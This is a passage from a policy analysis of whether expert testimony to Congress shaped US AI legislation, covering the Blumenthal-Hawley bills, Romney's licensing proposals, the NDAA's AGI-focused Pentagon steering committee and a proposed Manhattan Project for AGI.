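Three other signs are much weaker. One is a measure's resemblance to a witness's proposal, since witnesses, lobbyists and congressional staff read the same papers and borrow from one another. Resemblances can also be misleading. For example, on the tracking site LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists a New Jersey proposal on AI in the news media as an earlier version of a Senate bill on AGI and the military, apparently because both would create an AI committee.

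Even when a member who heard the testimony also sponsored the measure, the plan to legislate may have led to the testimony, because chairs tend to hold hearings on subjects they already want to legislate about. Testimony can be ruled out as an influence if the measure came first, but the order of events is not enough to establish that it had any effect.

| Measure | Closest testimony | Explicit citation | Similar content | Same member or committee | Testimony came first |
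|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Toner, September 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, September 2025 | Toner, September 2024 | None known | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Romney's framework and bill, 2024 | Alstott, September 2023 | None known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, announced June 2025 | Beall, June 2025 | None known | Partly | Yes | No |
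| Pentagon committee on AGI, December 2025 | Mitre, March 2025 | None known | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the later testing bill

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. They proposed an independent body to license the most advanced general-purpose models, liability for companies whose AI causes harm, export controls, disclosure rules, and protections for consumers and children. Helen Toner praised the framework in her written testimony a year later, so any influence ran from the senators to her. Sam Altman is a likelier source, since he had proposed a licensing agency to the senators' subcommittee in May 2023, but licensing was a common idea that year.

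On 29 September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require a company that trained a system with more than 10²⁶ operations to put it through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would collect data on dangers such as a system escaping human control or an enemy using it as a weapon.

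Toner had asked the same senators for disclosure and outside audits, which are milder than compulsory government testing. Mark Beall's advice was closer to the Senate bill. In June 2025 he had urged a House committee to back a classified programme that would test advanced systems for much the same dangers, and the bill also provides for classified tests. But he was not testifying to the Senate, and the advocacy group he worked for had other ways of reaching senators. The resemblance shows little more than that the idea was circulating by the summer of 2025.

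Like the rule that Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed in 2023, the bill would apply however far off AGI is.

### Romney's fears and his 2024 proposals

Romney was the senior Republican at the September 2023 hearing where Alstott testified. He made the remark reported in KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing* in his opening statement, before any witness spoke, though the headline could suggest that the witnesses had frightened him. He had told an audience in Utah much the same a month earlier. His most alarming example came from a recent briefing where, he said, senators had heard that about 100 scientists could recreate the smallpox virus and that AI would raise the number to a million.

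His prepared remarks also suggest that he came to the hearing with both the concern and a possible remedy in mind. In *Opening Statement*, Romney (2023) mentioned biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the first of his four questions for the panel was whether the United States should license the most advanced models.

He was much less sure how the remedy would work. He said the only promising idea he had heard was to control who got the most powerful chips, and he asked whether a new agency made sense. Alstott answered that the government needed to make somebody responsible for AI likely to kill millions of people.

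In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers from AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to tell the government about such a model, protect it from theft and get a licence before releasing it. The senators listed several options for who should oversee these rules, including the Commerce Department and a new agency. They attributed the concern about these dangers to experts in government, industry and academia, without singling out a witness.

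In December 2024 Romney introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the September 2023 hearing, co-sponsored it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

This is the strongest evidence of think-tank influence on a bill, because both leaders of the subcommittee backed a plan that resembled advice one witness had already given. But Alstott's ideas may have reached the senators through the White House, or through the proposal he had already sent to about 40 congressional staff, rather than through what he said at the hearing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same threshold for requiring companies to report on their models, and Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to shape that order.

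### Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced his bill in his opening remarks on 25 June 2025, so the witnesses' spoken testimony that day cannot have prompted it, though he could have read their written statements beforehand. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, he said the bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

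It is unclear whether he introduced it. Without a published text, nobody can compare its wording with what witnesses had told Congress, or see how it would deal with researchers' lack of a reliable way to test whether a system shares human values. He introduced a separate AI bill that week with the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government.

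### What Congress ordered the Pentagon to do

Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, provides for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in CSET's database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee. Its other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

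The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain
- assess where rival countries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- study how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and its future commanders
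- draw up a strategy for adopting such AI, with safeguards, a budget and ways for people to override it
- plan defences against rivals' use of advanced AI, including AGI

The second duty is the most relevant to when AGI will arrive. Congress had heard executives' forecasts and analysts' opinions of them without deciding whose to believe. It has now told senior military officials to look at where the technology is heading "across multiple time horizons". The committee doesn't have to name a year, though, and could satisfy the law by describing what might happen over five, ten and twenty years.

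The section developed from a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. LegiScan's *Comments* (2025) records no action on that bill after the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, but much of its wording reappears in the law. The table compares the law with the bill's text, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025).

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
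| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technology to analyse | The "current trajectory" towards AGI | The "forecasted trajectory" over several periods |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI, with possible loans and purchase commitments | For adopting and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |
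| Deadline for setting it up | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The changes weakened the link to AGI. Many people already call ChatGPT and similar systems general-purpose AI, so the Pentagon could write its whole adoption strategy about products it can buy today. Lawfare, which covers national security law, points out that the act leaves AGI undefined. Rounds's definition was loose, since a system only needed the "potential" to match people, but it would have given the committee a standard. Without it, officials can decide for themselves whether a new system approaches AGI, a question on which witnesses disagreed.

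### Whether the committee came from Mitre's testimony

Rounds introduced his bill about four months after Jim Mitre of RAND testified before the subcommittee Rounds chairs. The timing and Rounds's role as chair are both consistent with a link between the testimony and the bill.

The law's section on the steering committee matches Mitre's testimony only in part. Mitre thought the Pentagon was failing to anticipate the AI of the next few years, and a committee that studies forecasts is a reasonable response. He also wanted plans for losing control of an AI system, and the law covers how people could override one. But according to the transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee, he never asked for a steering committee. He mainly complained that officials were not working closely enough with the people building the most advanced models, and the law does not reserve a seat for an AI company.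 The section also does not directly address two of the five problems he raised, amateurs making weapons and an arms race that ends in accidental war.

The definition in Rounds's bill does not help identify its source either. Its phrase "match or exceed" is closer to an IBM definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) than to Mitre's wording, but that similarity does not show that IBM wrote the bill.

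Rounds was also interested in AGI well before he heard Mitre. In May 2024 he, Chuck Schumer and two other senators published a roadmap for AI policy, based on the AI Insight Forums. They asked Senate committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, work out how likely and serious its risks were, and make policy on that basis. Hodan Omaar of ITIF had made a similar recommendation to the December 2023 forum. If a think-tank analyst gave Rounds the idea of studying AGI, it could as easily have been Omaar as Mitre. However, more than 150 people took part in the forums, and the senators did not say who had suggested what.

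Others also had chances to influence the bill. Just before Mitre spoke, the subcommittee had met in private with the Pentagon's chief AI office, among others. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts section 1535 as a victory. In *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence*, the trade reporter Weber (2025) took different ideas for legislation from Mitre's hearing, describing proposals for faster adoption of AI and easier purchasing.

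Committee records might have settled the matter, but the subcommittee wrote its part of the defence bill in closed session on 8 or 9 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's public summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, lists several AI measures but no committee on AGI. The summary may omit some measures, but it suggests that the provision was added to the bill later, after Rounds had introduced his own version.

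AGORA's entry dates the proposal to 14 March 2025, 11 days before Mitre testified, but that date probably belongs to an unrelated bill about a grave in a veterans' cemetery. Congress reused that bill's number for the final defence act.

Mitre's testimony may have encouraged Rounds, then, but there is no documented link between the two.

### What the Pentagon has done since

On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), makes the same argument as Toner and Mitre. Without naming any experts, Banks wrote that many predicted AI might soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. He added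 that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, so it was wise to prepare for both.

Banks's questions were more specific than the law. He asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own progress, whether that could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would notice if China was close to it. Congress would learn more about timing from good answers to these questions than from another executive's prediction.

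Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June, three months after the deadline, that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. They noted that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. No announcement seems to have followed by early December.

They also identified weaknesses in the design. The committee has no staff or budget, and its members are very busy and may send deputies. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Some Pentagon committees have got things done, on software for instance, but others have produced little beyond a report. Hegseth's priorities may also be an obstacle. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, while the law calls for a strategy "risk-informed" enough to include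 safeguards.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the mission did not change and that existing programmes continue. The new name is probably not a response to the law, even though the head of the office has a seat on the steering committee, and it is probably not a sign that officials expect superintelligence soon.

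The committee's report will be a better test of whether senior officers seriously examined the forecasts. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part, so outsiders should be able to read it by February 2027.

With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for the next defence act from a group that supports veterans in politics, includes two on AGI. One would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the chief AI officer responsible for dealing with threats from AGI. Neither depends on a prediction of when AGI will arrive, but the first would give Congress a yearly estimate to compare with witnesses' testimony.

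### The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China and whose 12 members are appointed by congressional leaders, made a far more ambitious proposal in its November 2024 annual report. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a race to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating for supplies.

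The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They did not say when such a system might arrive, although the date matters a great deal to a crash programme. A race might decide who gets AGI first if it is three years away, but if it is thirty years away, the money could go on hardware that is obsolete long before then.

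At the commission's own hearing on emerging technology in February 2024, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND testified about how the Chinese military might use generative AI to spread propaganda. That is a reason to worry about Chinese AI, but it does not support a race to build AGI. It is not clear that any witness asked the commission for an AGI programme. Soon after the commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the report did not back up its premise that China was racing towards AGI.

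Several of the people who testified to Congress held views that weighed against the plan. Eric Schmidt thought it vital that the United States reach superintelligence before China, yet in March 2025 he, Alexandr Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published a paper opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. They expected China to see such a project as a bid for domination and to respond by sabotaging it or racing to build AGI itself. Mitre gave the Senate a similar warning that month about countries misjudging one another.

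President Trump's executive order of November 2025 on the Genesis Mission also uses the commission's phrase, comparing the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But the order is about using AI to speed up scientific research, and its wording is not evidence that the White House adopted the commission's plan. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress provided for a committee to plan for AGI but gave it no budget.

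### The April 2026 roundtable

Lawmakers were still seeking this kind of advice in 2026, sometimes outside formal hearings. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a discussion called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, calls it a roundtable. The event was quieter than a hearing but not secret, since the story quotes members and speakers by name.

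The speakers included Beall, of the AI Policy Network, and Robert Atkinson, who founded ITIF, the think tank where Omaar had worked. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Atkinson did not think AI would kill people, but he wanted the government to spend heavily on safety research because too little was known about how the models worked. Beall warned that the United States could lose its lead if Congress did not address the main national security problems. Neither man is quoted giving a date for AGI.

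In April 2026, the members sounded more worried about time than the experts did. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would pass sensible safeguards and pictured the house on fire in ten years. Dave Min said that constituents would start to feel the effects "very soon". Several members were alarmed by Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was limiting to selected customers because of its hacking ability. In 2023, when such systems did not yet exist, senators had asked witnesses to imagine what they might do.

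If a bill comes out of that discussion, its origins may be even harder to trace. A formal hearing produces written statements and an official transcript, but the only public record of a roundtable may be a few sentences that a reporter wrote down.
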